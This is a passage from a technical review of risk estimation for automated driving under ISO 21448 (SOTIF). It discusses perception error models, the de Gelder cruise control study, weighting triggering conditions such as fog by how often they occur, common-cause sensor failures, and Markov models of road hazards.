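Droplets, hot air above the road and the sensor itself all blur the edges of an object, which leads to errors in its estimated size and position. A blurred car may look larger or smaller than it is, and the system then gets its distance wrong as well. A droplet that covers only part of the car distorts its image unevenly.

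Overlap between two vehicles can make the system merge them into one, even in perfect weather. Perception software typically produces several boxes around each vehicle and has to delete the duplicates. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it deletes the box with the lower confidence score. When one car is largely in front of another, the software may delete the second car as a duplicate. In that case, the model removes one car from the list and changes the size and position of the other.

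At each time step, the network calculates the probability of each error from the current weather and the true positions of all objects. The simulation uses these probabilities to draw errors at random, applies them to the list of objects, and passes the altered list to the control software. The software's response changes the distances between the vehicles and therefore the error probabilities at the next step.

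Fei and colleagues compared this model with ideal sensing in three scenarios:

- **A stationary car in darkness.** The system lost the car repeatedly for short periods, but the vehicle braked almost exactly as it did with ideal sensing.
- **A moving car in fog and rain.** The measured size and distance of the car ahead fluctuated, and the system often lost it briefly. The vehicle's speed hardly changed, but its acceleration became noisy and uneven.
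- **A cut-out.** The car ahead changed lanes and revealed another car in front of it. During the manoeuvre the system sometimes merged the two into one wide object that seemed closer than it was. The vehicle braked sharply without need.

The cut-out is the most interesting of these because its triggering condition is an arrangement of traffic, which weather data could not reveal.

The mild result in darkness is harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues suggest that the control software has enough inertia or filtering to bridge short gaps in detection. However, they describe no memory between time steps. If the draws are independent, the model makes long gaps almost impossible, as calculated above, whereas a real camera in the dark might lose the car for longer. The results are also traces of speed and distance rather than failure rates over many runs, so they do not yet provide a conditional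 probability of harm.

The network is a proof of concept based on physical relationships and engineering assumptions, and Fei and colleagues have not yet calibrated it on data from real sensors. They conclude that including such failures makes simulations agree better with physical behaviour, but their three scenarios compare the model only with ideal sensing. They plan to add glare and blocked lenses, so the model does not yet cover low sun or a dirty lens.

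Their approach and that of Piazzoni and colleagues have opposite strengths. A causal model can produce errors for fog conditions that nobody has recorded, but those errors may not match what would really happen. A model fitted to data reproduces errors that did happen, but only in the conditions that were recorded.

### Limiting the sensors directly

Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, simulate the insufficiency that results from a triggering condition instead of the condition itself, because they consider the number of scenarios with potential triggering conditions unmanageable. The insufficiencies they list include a reduced field of view, lower accuracy, a misaligned sensor and slower processing. To simulate a shorter range, they delete all lidar points beyond a certain distance. One such test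 can represent snow, fog and any other condition that shortens the range.

They reduced the range in steps, with a top speed of 80 km/h. The vehicle had no collisions at 80, 60 or 45 m. At 30 m the probability of a collision was 0.66, and at 20 and 15 m it was 1. In a second series they added noise to the lidar data. The vehicle behaved hazardously at noise densities of 0.75% and above but collided only at the highest level, about 6%.

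These tests need little computation and give clear thresholds, which developers can use as requirements for the sensors. However, it is hard to determine which weather corresponds to a range of 30 m. Heavy snow is defined as visibility of up to 500 m, but this definition does not state how far a lidar can detect objects in that snow. If an engineer entered 500 m as the range, heavy snow would have no effect on this vehicle.

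In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) inject errors between perception and control without modelling the sensors. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with one of six kinds of error. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in direction, delays and phantom objects significantly increased the odds of a collision. A straight-line drift in the measured position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Unlike the model of Piazzoni and colleagues, this method can add phantom objects. But it deliberately leaves out what causes the errors, so its results cannot show whether fog is more dangerous than rain.

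### How often there is fog

The Bayesian network of Fei and colleagues might seem to include the frequency of fog, since fog is one of its variables and must have a probability distribution. But the simulation does not use that distribution. Write $f$ for a particular density of fog and $k$ for the contrast that results, and leave the other variables aside. The probability of missing the car in this fog is

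$$P(\text{miss}\mid f)=\frac{P(f)\sum_k P(k\mid f)\,P(\text{miss}\mid k)}{P(f)}=\sum_k P(k\mid f)\,P(\text{miss}\mid k).$$

$P(f)$ cancels because the scenario already specifies the fog. Raising the network's probability of fog from 1% of driving time to 50% would not change the probabilities of error in any simulated run in fog. Only variables that the scenario does not specify keep their own distribution. If it does not specify the condition of the lens, for instance, the result depends on the network's probability of scratches.

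The same is true of rendering, where the user chooses the rain rate or the visibility. Piazzoni and colleagues, however, did not separate their data by weather, so the detection rates in their model are averages over whatever weather the recordings contain. Such an average does not give the detection rate in fog, and it matches the average in a customer's driving only if the customer encounters the same mix of weather.

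Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues multiply their results by a probability of occurrence. They use 0.368 for a range of 60 m (level 1), 0.135 for 45 m (level 2), and so on down to 0.0067 for 15 m (level 5). These values equal $e^{-k}$ for level $k$, so they depend only on how the levels are numbered. The vehicle always collides at both 20 m and 15 m, and the severity is almost the same in the 2024 study, but the calculated risk is $e$ (about 2.7) times as high at 20 m. Testing one more level between the two would have raised this ratio to $e^2$ (about 7.4), even with the same vehicle and weather.

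## What happens to a risk estimate when occurrence is left out?

A risk estimate that ignores how often a triggering condition occurs can be many times too high or too low, and can make the more dangerous of two vehicles look safer. The error depends on how the assessor uses the simulation results. The 2021 study at the centre of the dispute is a useful test case because its results are detailed enough to calculate how the missing probabilities would change the risk estimate.

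### The cruise control study

Under ISO 26262, experts grade exposure, severity and controllability by judgement, and two experts may grade the same hazard differently. de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, proposed calculating all three from data and simulation instead. They measure risk as the expected number of moderate or worse injuries per hour of driving. After sorting traffic into scenario classes, such as cut-ins, they calculate the risk of each class $C$ as

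$$\text{Risk}(C)=\text{Exposure}(C)\cdot\text{Severity}(C)\cdot\text{Controllability}(C).$$

Exposure is the number of times per hour that the vehicle encounters a scenario of this class, and it comes from recorded driving. The other two factors come from simulation. Severity is the average probability that an encounter causes an injury if no driver intervenes. Controllability is the share of this probability that remains when a driver can intervene, so it is 0 if the driver prevents every injury and 1 if the driver prevents none. Severity times controllability is therefore the probability of injury per encounter when a driver can intervene, and the formula multiplies this by the number of encounters per hour.

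The system under test was a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep its distance from a car ahead. A simulated driver takes over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds. In the study's three scenario classes, the car ahead brakes, another car cuts in, or the vehicle catches up with a slower one. De Gelder and colleagues counted 1,300 cases of a car braking ahead, 297 cut-ins and 291 slower vehicles in 63 hours of recordings from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove the same 50 km route six times.

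For each class, they fitted a probability distribution to the recorded speeds and gaps and simulated 10,000 encounters drawn from it, then ran more simulations focused on the most critical combinations. They corrected for these extra runs, so common speeds and gaps still counted for more in the result than rare ones. They used an existing model based on 1,406 rear-end crashes to convert impact speeds into probabilities of injury.

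They then repeated the simulations with each of two triggering conditions. The first was limited braking, with a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s², as might happen on a slippery road. The second was poor visibility, in which the driver could see only 60 m ahead, as in fog. The cruise control kept its full sensor range because fog has little effect on the radar that such systems typically use.

The full results are also in a chapter of de Gelder's doctoral dissertation, *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* (2022). The table converts them to injuries per million hours, and its last row gives the total for the three classes.

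| Scenario class | Encounters per hour | No condition | Limited braking | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.72 | 239 | 5.72 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 17.5 | 22.6 | 17.5 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.62 | 0.000768 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Sum | – | 23.2 | 307 | 69.8 |

When the car ahead brakes, limited braking raises the risk by a factor of about 42. (The study's text gives a factor of about 50, which does not match its own figures.) Most of this increase occurs because the driver can prevent fewer injuries. With normal brakes, the driver prevents 97.5% of the injuries that the cruise control alone would cause, but with limited braking only 24%. In cut-ins, the driver can rarely prevent injuries even with normal brakes, so limited braking makes little difference.

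Poor visibility has no effect in two of the classes because the other car is already within 60 m whenever there is any danger. But when the vehicle catches up with a slower one, the risk is about 60,000 times as high as in clear air. This ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the clear-air estimate is almost as large as the estimate itself, and de Gelder and colleagues warn that the true value could be ten times lower.

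Poor visibility is also an odd example of a triggering condition, because the cruise control behaves the same with and without it. The fog affects only the driver's ability to step in, so in ISO's terms it changes controllability and is not a trigger. Its frequency still matters, because any circumstance that changes the probability of harm affects the overall risk according to how often it occurs.

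### A comparison or a risk per hour?

Putze and colleagues mention the missing probabilities in one sentence of their literature review but do not work out the consequences. They call the study's approach "particularly relevant" and credit it with inspiring their own. They also consider its model of controllability and the validity of its simulations debatable, and they object that exposure to a scenario class cannot be independent of the automated system. A cruise control that leaves longer gaps, for instance, might attract more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings experienced.

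Their statement about the triggering conditions is correct, but de Gelder and colleagues had already made the same point. In a note on their results table, de Gelder and colleagues state that the risk estimates do not consider the exposure of the triggering condition, and in their discussion they describe this as an unsolved problem. They present the runs as an illustration of how the method could be used for SOTIF, and write that they calculated the risk with and without a condition "for comparison".

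The results need no weights if they are used only to compare conditions. By the sums in the table, an hour of driving with limited braking is about 13 times as dangerous as an hour with normal brakes, however often roads are slippery. A developer can act on such a comparison. De Gelder and colleagues suggest, for example, adding a subsystem that detects poor visibility and reduces the vehicle's speed. The developer would still want to know how common fog is before paying for the subsystem.

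The study expresses all nine results as a risk per hour, and De Gelder and colleagues write that the output of their method can be compared with road crash statistics. Those statistics cover all kinds of weather, in proportion to how much people drive in each. The figure of 307 injuries per million hours applies to someone who always drives on slippery roads, so comparing it with those statistics would overstate the danger. The objection applies in full to that use. The study does not make this comparison, but the unit "per hour" does not show readers that it would be misleading.

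The recordings could not have supplied the missing probabilities, because the drivers made their trips in daytime and good weather, so the data contain no fog. The exposure used in the poor-visibility runs is therefore the number of slower vehicles per hour in clear weather. Even within these 63 hours, the number of encounters per hour varied more than a constant rate would allow. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that it depends on factors such as the type of road and the time of day, and it might well depend on fog too.

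Their method can account for the missing factor, because it allows the definition of a scenario class to include a triggering condition. With recordings from all kinds of weather, an assessor could treat "catching up with a slower vehicle in fog" as its own class. The exposure of that class would then include the frequency of fog, and the risk per hour would need no further correction.

### Later work at TNO

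TNO, where most of the study's authors worked, has since refined other parts of the estimate. De Gelder repeated the caveat in the dissertation and left the statistics of triggering conditions and their dependence on the scenario to future work.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, went back to the same 63 hours of data and a similar cruise control, this time to calculate how uncertain the risk estimate is. They used the same three scenario classes without imposing fog or slippery roads. The standard error was about 22% of the estimated risk when the car ahead braked, 56% for slower vehicles and 75% for cut-ins. Almost all of this uncertainty came from the small number of recorded encounters, and very little from the number of simulations. These percentages describe the risk in conditions like those of the recordings. They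 do not include the error from omitting a condition that the recordings lack.

Also in 2023, Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, named fog, glare and a frosted lens as reasons why a camera may fail without being defective. Their formula for residual risk adds up the risks of all scenario classes within the operational design domain but has no separate factor for such conditions. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a more general calculation. An assessor multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario, then integrates the product over all scenarios in the domain. If a scenario's description includes the weather, this integral already contains the probability of fog and needs no separate factor for it, but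 someone still has to find that probability.

Another TNO study shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the weight given to each condition. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) estimated the probability of a collision from 2,916 recorded cut-ins, using the same driver model with two methods of fitting a distribution to the speeds and distances. Kernel density estimation replaces each recorded cut-in with a small bell curve and averages the curves. A normalizing flow uses a neural network trained to reshape a standard bell curve until it fits the data. Kernel density estimation gave a collision probability roughly 40 times as high as the normalizing flow did.

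Both distributions were based on the same recordings, and the researchers could not tell which answer was closer to the truth. The distributions differ mainly in how much probability they assign to rare, extreme cut-ins, where most of the collisions happen. A factor of 40 is about as large as the effect of limited braking when the car ahead brakes. TNO's researchers therefore have good reason to estimate the frequencies of speeds and gaps so carefully, and the same applies to the frequency of a slippery road.

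### The weighted estimate

The correct way to combine the simulation results follows from the law of total probability. Suppose that there are $n$ triggering conditions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and that no two of them ever occur together. Write $T_0$ for the case in which none of them is present. Every encounter then belongs to exactly one of these cases, so the probability of harm $H$ in an encounter is the sum of the probabilities of harm in each case:

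$$P(H)=\sum_{i=0}^{n}P(H\cap T_i)=\sum_{i=0}^{n}P(T_i)\,P(H\mid T_i),\qquad P(T_0)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(T_i).$$

The second step uses only the definition of conditional probability. A simulation that imposes the condition estimates $P(H\mid T_i)$, and the weight $P(T_i)$ has to come from another source. Multiplying $P(H)$ by the number of encounters per hour gives the risk per hour.

If conditions can occur together, the assessor has to treat each combination as a separate case. A slippery road in fog, for example, needs its own weight and simulations, because a crash may be more likely there than either condition alone would suggest. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 cases.

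de Gelder and colleagues describe a simpler correction. If a triggering condition is equally likely in every scenario class, they write, an assessor can multiply the calculated risk by the exposure of the condition. (They doubt that this independence is easy to justify.) The product is only one term of the sum, however. To get the total, the assessor must also add the risk from the time when the condition is absent.

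Suppose that roads are slippery for 1% of driving time and that traffic is otherwise the same. By the cruise control study's figures, slippery roads would then contribute $0.01\times307$, or about 3.1 injuries per million hours, and the rest of the driving would contribute $0.99\times23.2$, or about 23.0. The total is 26, which is 12% more than if roads were never slippery. Slippery roads would have to make up about 8% of driving time to double the risk.

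In the same calculation, fog during 1% of driving time raises the risk from slower vehicles about 600 times, from 0.0008 to 0.47 injuries per million hours. The total for all three classes rises by only 2%, from 23.2 to 23.7, because cut-ins and braking cars cause far more injuries and in this model fog doesn't change the risk from either. Someone who saw only the 60,000-fold increase in the simulations might spend the safety budget on fog when it would be better spent on cut-ins.

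### Two systems in fog

Conditions still carry weights in a risk estimate that leaves out their probabilities. An assessor who averages all test results gives every tested condition the same weight, and one who never tests in fog gives fog a weight of zero. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such accidental weights can affect the estimate.

Two automated vehicles, A and B, encounter fog in 1% of encounters and clear air in the other 99%. In simulation, A crashes with a probability of 0.02 per encounter in fog and 0.00001 in clear air. B copes better with fog, with a crash probability of 0.005, but is worse in clear air, with 0.0003. The weighted risk of A is

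$$0.01\times0.02+0.99\times0.00001\approx0.00021,$$

and that of B is

$$0.01\times0.005+0.99\times0.0003\approx0.00035.$$

| Weight given to fog | Risk of A | Risk of B | Apparently safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (fog runs only) | 0.02 | 0.005 | B |
| 50% (equal weights) | 0.010 | 0.0027 | B |
| 1% (true share) | 0.00021 | 0.00035 | A |
| 0% (fog ignored) | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | A |

Equal weights overstate the risk of A by a factor of about 48, because almost all of A's crashes happen in fog and equal weights make fog 50 times as common as it really is. For the same reason, an assessor who reported the result of the fog runs as A's overall risk would overstate it by a factor of about 95.

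Ignoring fog understates the risk of A by a factor of about 21. If a condition has probability $p$ and makes a crash $r$ times as likely, the true risk is $1+p(r-1)$ times the risk without the condition. For A, $r$ is 2,000, so fog accounts for 95% of the risk even though it occurs in only one encounter in a hundred. For B, $r$ is about 17, and ignoring fog makes the estimate only 14% too low. An assessor therefore can't tell from a condition's frequency alone whether it is safe to leave out.

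Equal weights also put the two vehicles in the wrong order. B's risk is about 65% higher than A's, but B appears almost four times as safe. An authority that compared the vehicles by their average result over a catalogue of tests, half of them in fog, would therefore prefer B. Ignoring fog happens to give the right order here, but it greatly exaggerates the difference by making A look 30 times as safe as B.

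Leaving out occurrence does not change every estimate by the same factor, so the vehicle or software version with the lowest estimate may not be the safest. A developer who tunes a vehicle to do well in an unweighted catalogue may accept more crashes in clear air in return for fewer in fog, even if this makes the vehicle more dangerous overall.

### How precise must the weight be?

To choose between A and B, nobody needs to know that fog occurs in exactly 1% of encounters. The two vehicles are equally safe when fog has the probability $p$ for which

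$$0.02\,p+0.00001\,(1-p)=0.005\,p+0.0003\,(1-p).$$

This gives $p\approx0.019$. If fog occurs in less than about 1.9% of encounters, A is safer, and if it occurs in more, B is.

Suppose weather records show that the share is between 0.5% and 1.5%. Over this range the risk of A almost triples, from 0.00011 to 0.00031, so the assessor cannot state it precisely. But A remains the safer vehicle throughout, so the assessor can choose without better data. If the range were 1% to 3%, the assessor could not tell which vehicle was safer, and a better estimate of the frequency of fog would be worth getting. More simulations would not help, because the crash probabilities in this example are already known.

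The answer also depends on where the vehicles will drive. In a valley where 5% of encounters take place in fog, the risk is about 0.0010 for A and 0.0005 for B, so the operator there should choose B.

An acceptance criterion also leads to a break-even frequency. If the acceptable crash probability per encounter is $L$, and a vehicle crashes with probability $a$ in fog and $b$ in clear air, it meets the criterion as long as

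$$p\le\frac{L-b}{a-b},$$

provided that fog makes a crash more likely. With a limit of 0.0005, A is acceptable if fog occurs in up to about 2.5% of encounters, and B if it occurs in up to about 4.3%.

Break-even figures are useful when the company that tests a component does not know how often each condition occurs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes such a division of work for software that detects objects in lidar data. The supplier tests the detector against a performance target in each triggering condition, and the vehicle manufacturer supplies how often each condition occurs in operation. If the detector falls short of the target in one condition, the supplier can change the detector's threshold for that condition. The manufacturer can also exclude the condition from the operational design domain or compensate elsewhere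 in the vehicle, for instance in motion planning.

### Many conditions at once

The law of total probability becomes unwieldy when many conditions can overlap. Putze and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound that sums the product $P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$ over every known triple of a triggering condition $T$, a hazardous behaviour $B$ and a hazardous event $E$. To cover only injuries of a certain severity, they add a fifth factor, the probability of that severity given $T$, $B$, $E$ and $H$.

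Putze and colleagues note that an assessor could omit the hazardous behaviour from the causal chain. If the assessor omits the hazardous event too, each term becomes $P(T)\,P(H\mid T)$, the same product as in the law of total probability. The longer version is useful when different kinds of evidence cover different steps, for example when a developer knows from test drives how often the vehicle follows too closely and from traffic data how often trucks lose their load.

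The more the triples overlap, the further the bound exceeds the true probability. If 30% of a vehicle's crashes happen on slippery roads in fog, and the assessor counts each of these under both conditions, the sum is 1.3 times the true probability. This error is on the safe side, and with $k$ triples the sum can never exceed $k$ times the probability of harm. But with hundreds of triples, the error could be large enough to make an acceptable vehicle appear unacceptable. Putze and colleagues suggest subtracting the overlaps in such cases, as de Gelder and colleagues do for overlapping scenario classes. This requires an estimate of how often the conditions occur together.

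A more serious limitation is the assumption that harm arises only from known triples. If harm can also arise in other ways, its true probability may be higher than the "upper bound".

If fog is the only triggering condition the assessor has found for the two vehicles in the fog example, the sum has a single term for each vehicle, $0.01\times0.02=0.0002$ for A and $0.01\times0.005=0.00005$ for B. The result for A is only 5% too low, but the result for B is about a seventh of the true risk, because most of B's crashes happen in clear air for reasons that are not on the list. B again appears to be four times as safe as A, even though the assessor has weighted fog correctly.

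The law of total probability includes these crashes under $T_0$, the case in which no listed condition is present, but the simulation of that case must reproduce their causes. If B crashes in clear air because it mistakes a kind of roadside advertisement for a truck, and the simulator has no such advertisements, the estimate of $P(H\mid T_0)$ will be too low as well. A road test would include the advertisements at their natural frequency whether or not anyone had thought of them.

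## Which probability is the right weight?

"The probability of fog" can mean the share of driving time with fog, the number of times per hour that the vehicle enters fog, or the probability of fog when a particular situation arises, such as catching up with a slower car. Each is the right weight for a different kind of simulation result. All three depend on where and when the vehicle drives.

### Time and onsets

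Two conditions can take up the same share of driving time but begin at very different rates, because the share is the number of onsets per hour multiplied by the average duration in hours. Suppose a vehicle drives for 250 hours and meets 30 spells of rain lasting 10 minutes each and 900 spells of glare lasting 20 seconds each. Rain and glare each take up five hours, or 2% of driving time, but rain begins 0.12 times per hour and glare 3.6 times, which is thirty times as often.

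The right weight depends on whether the vehicle fails at the onset of a condition or at any moment while it lasts. Suppose the camera takes a moment to adapt, and the vehicle brakes for no reason at one onset in 10,000. The weight is then the onset rate, and glare causes unintended braking $3.6\times10^{-4}$ times per hour, while rain causes it only $1.2\times10^{-5}$ times. If the vehicle can instead fail at any moment during the condition, say once per 100 hours of it, the weight is the share of time. Both conditions then contribute $0.02\times0.01=2\times10^{-4}$ failures per hour. An assessor who multiplied the 2% by the failure probability per onset would get $2\times10^{-6}$, which is not a rate per hour. Reading it as one would understate the effect of glare by a factor of 180.

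Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW handled this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They use one formula for short-lived scenarios and another for lasting ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}}=(\lambda_s\,p_b)\,p_c\,p_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda_{\text{injury}}=(p_s\,\lambda_b)\,p_c\,p_i.$$

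In the first, $\lambda_s$ is the number of scenarios per hour and $p_b$ is the probability of hazardous behaviour in each. In the second, $p_s$ is the share of driving time spent in the scenario and $\lambda_b$ is the rate of hazardous behaviour during it. In both, $p_c$ is the probability that a collision follows and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision injures someone. ISO 26262 likewise grades exposure by frequency or by duration.

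Encountering a car stopped partly in the vehicle's lane is a short-lived scenario. In an example with simplified numbers, Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that the vehicle always hits the car if it fails to react, and that one collision in ten is fatal. To cause no more than one death per billion hours, the vehicle can fail to react in at most one in two million such encounters. Following a truck is a lasting scenario, because the vehicle could brake too little or accelerate at any time.

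*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also accepts exposure in either form. It then requires the probability of each concrete version of the scenario, given that the scenario occurs. This probability can also account for fog, as one of the variables that describe the concrete version.

### Weather changes traffic

When a simulation places a slower car ahead of the vehicle in fog, two things have to coincide on a real road. For a scenario class $C$ and a triggering condition $T$, the contribution to the risk per hour is

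$$\lambda_C\cdot P(T\mid C)\cdot P(H\mid C,T),$$

where $\lambda_C$ is the number of encounters per hour in all weather and $H$ is the harm. The weight $P(T\mid C)$ is the share of these encounters in which the condition is present. It equals the condition's share of driving time only if encounters are equally frequent with and without the condition.

A condition's share of driving time often differs from its share of encounters. Suppose it rains during 5% of driving time, and the vehicle catches up with four slower cars per hour on dry roads but twelve per hour in rain, because rain causes congestion. The average is $0.95\times4+0.05\times12=4.4$ encounters per hour, of which 0.6 take place in rain. The right weight is therefore $0.6/4.4$, or about 14%, and using 5% would make the contribution of rain 2.7 times too small. For encounters with cyclists, using the share of driving time would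 probably make the contribution of rain too large, since fewer people cycle in the rain.

A similar problem arises if the acceptance criterion is per kilometre. A vehicle that spends 2% of its driving time in fog, at half its usual speed, covers about 1% of its distance there.

Triggering conditions also depend on each other. If it rains 5% of the time and roads are slippery 6% of the time, multiplying the two gives a 0.3% probability that both occur together. But if roads are always slippery when it rains, the two conditions coincide 5% of the time, almost 17 times as often. The error matters because, as Werling and colleagues point out, rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance. A model that draws rain and friction independently will too rarely combine a late detection with a long braking distance. For conditions that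 tend to exclude each other, such as dense fog and strong wind, multiplication gives too high a figure.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes dependence among triggering conditions, and between these conditions and scenarios, as an open challenge.

### Two sensors in the rain

Automated vehicles carry several sensors so that one can detect what another misses. If each of two sensors misses one object in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both miss only one object in a million. Bad weather can invalidate this calculation because it affects both sensors at once. Engineers call such an influence a common cause.

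Suppose that 5% of encounters with an object take place in rain, and that each sensor misses the object with a probability of 0.1 in rain and 0.001 in dry weather. Suppose also that the misses are independent as long as the weather stays the same. The probability that both sensors miss the object is then

$$0.05\times0.1^2+0.95\times0.001^2\approx0.0005.$$

If an assessor did not separate the data by weather, they would find that each sensor misses an object with an average probability of $0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.001=0.00595$. Squaring this average gives about 0.000035 as the probability that both sensors miss, which is 14 times too low. Rain accounts for 99.8% of the joint misses, so their probability is nearly proportional to the frequency of rain.

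In general, if the miss probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ vary with the weather,

$$P(\text{both miss})=\bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\operatorname{Cov}(p_1,p_2).$$

The bars stand for averages over all weather, and the covariance measures whether the two sensors tend to perform badly in the same weather. It is negative if, for example, a camera fails mainly in glare, a lidar fails mainly in rain, and the two conditions never coincide. Joint misses are then rarer than the product of the averages implies. If each condition accounts for 2% of encounters and the miss probabilities are the same as before, the joint miss probability is about 0.000005, while the product is 0.000009. The argument for combining different types of sensor is therefore strongest when they have different triggering conditions.

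ISO 21448 allows for this argument. According to a passage quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), developers can reduce the validation targets for insufficiencies that cause harm only in combination, "subject to independence considerations". *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends two separate sensing channels, each able to operate the vehicle if the other is temporarily unavailable, and notes that overlapping fields of view alone do not make sensors independent. However, even separate channels are exposed to the same rain, which can make their errors dependent.

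Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed. In another of BMW's simplified examples, the vehicle brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability cautiously, by adding one to the misses and two to the encounters. If the misses are independent, the probability that the vehicle fails to brake is $1.1\times10^{-5}$. Testing the vehicle as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same figure, 100 times as many.

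But if all the misses came from a condition present in 5% of encounters, each sensor's miss probability in that condition would be 20 times its average. The probability that the vehicle fails to brake would be about $2\times10^{-4}$, roughly 20 times the estimate, and most of the saving would not be real.

Werling and colleagues introduce independence only as a first step, then give examples where it fails. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. A slippery road can impair both the steering and the emergency stop meant to compensate for impaired steering. They therefore advise keeping even a weak influence in the model if it acts on several sensors, because an analyst who examined each sensor separately might dismiss it.

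Experiments suggest that weather is a common cause, degrading several sensors at once. *RAF* (2026), which presents a method for combining camera, lidar and radar data, reports that lidar and radar both return very few points in bad weather. Adding a camera to existing lidar-radar systems improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made detection worse. Calculating the joint probability of sensor failures requires recordings that show what several sensors missed at the same moment. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, public datasets on adverse conditions focus on weather and contain few compound faults.

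### Hazards that come and go

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a risk model that includes the timing of dangerous situations, which it calls road hazards. In SOTIF terms, a road hazard belongs to exposure or occurrence and is not a hazard, because it lies outside the vehicle. Each road hazard begins at random and lasts for a random time. An accident requires both a road hazard and a failure by the vehicle to deal with it.

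In the model, the vehicle moves between a few states, starting with normal driving. When a road hazard begins, the perception system either recognises it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may disappear by itself, cause an accident or be recognised late, in which case an accident may still follow. Another state represents false alarms. The time spent in each state is exponentially distributed, which makes the model a continuous-time Markov chain, so a computer can calculate the probability of an accident by any given time without random simulation.

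The researchers estimated the rates from drone recordings of German motorways, using only traffic that moved at 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a road hazard whenever two cars would have collided within five seconds under certain assumptions about braking and accelerating. They found more than 16,000 hazards. The average gap between them was about 18 seconds, a rate of 197.4 per hour. The hazards lasted 4.2 seconds on average, which means they ended at a rate of 856.3 per hour.

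The figure of 197.4 is per hour of hazard-free driving, because the gap runs from the end of one hazard to the start of the next. A full cycle of one gap and one hazard takes about 22.4 seconds, so a vehicle meets about 160 road hazards per hour of driving and spends 19% of its time in them.

Over 9,100 hours, the longest period in the study, this adds up to about 1.5 million hazards. If the vehicle overlooks one in 10,000, it overlooks about 146. With the lowest accident probabilities in the study, about 1.1 in 10,000 overlooked hazards lead to an accident, so the probability of an accident is about 1.6%. Popov and colleagues report almost 2%, and 8% if the vehicle overlooks five times as many. A probability of almost 2% would meet the benchmark they cite for human drivers in Germany, one severe accident per 100,000 hours. But they also cite an estimate that real perception systems miss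 about one object in 100, which by the same arithmetic would cause accidents at about 18 times the benchmark rate.

Failures to respond to a correctly recognised hazard are even more damaging, because they can occur at every hazard. With a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per recognised hazard, the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours rose above 80%. False alarms had almost no effect.

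The researchers also varied the average time a hazard stayed overlooked, from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and this made no difference either. That is because their model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, however long it stays overlooked. On a real road, overlooking a hazard for three seconds is surely more dangerous than overlooking it for one, so the result is not a reason to neglect duration.

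The model also uses one miss probability and one set of accident probabilities in all weather conditions. If rain raises both, multiplying their averages understates the risk, just as it does for two sensors. The researchers acknowledge that overlooked hazards may differ from the rest and that the exponential distribution would fail a formal test of fit to their data.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extended the model to several operating conditions. The vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow (above or below 15 m/s), and braking or not braking, which makes eight states. Only braking counts as a road hazard. An accident is serious if the vehicle is fast and minor if it is slow.

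They found that the same perception failure caused the most serious accidents during fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through them. At low speed, the failure was worse at intersections than between them. They conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections. A driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) with an accident rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour in every hazardous state had a 1.2% probability of leading to a serious accident within 9,100 hours, and about a 2% probability of leading to a minor one. When both perception and the driving policy could fail, the policy's response to hazards recognised in time had the most influence on the result.

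These rankings depend on how often the vehicle enters each state, and the model can overestimate how often rare transitions occur. The recordings contain 3,111 cases in which a vehicle left the state of fast, non-braking driving at an intersection. The vehicle started to brake while still fast and at the intersection in only two of them. The average wait before those two events was two seconds, which the researchers convert to a rate of 1,800 per hour, the highest rate among the seven transitions out of that state. If the seven rates compete, as the researchers describe, the modelled vehicle starts to brake in a quarter of cases. Dividing the two events by the total time spent in the state would have given about 0.6 per hour. The researchers say they initially ignore differences in how likely the transitions are. Until someone corrects this, the model supports the method better than it supports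 any ranking of which driving conditions deserve priority.

### How the vehicle changes what it meets

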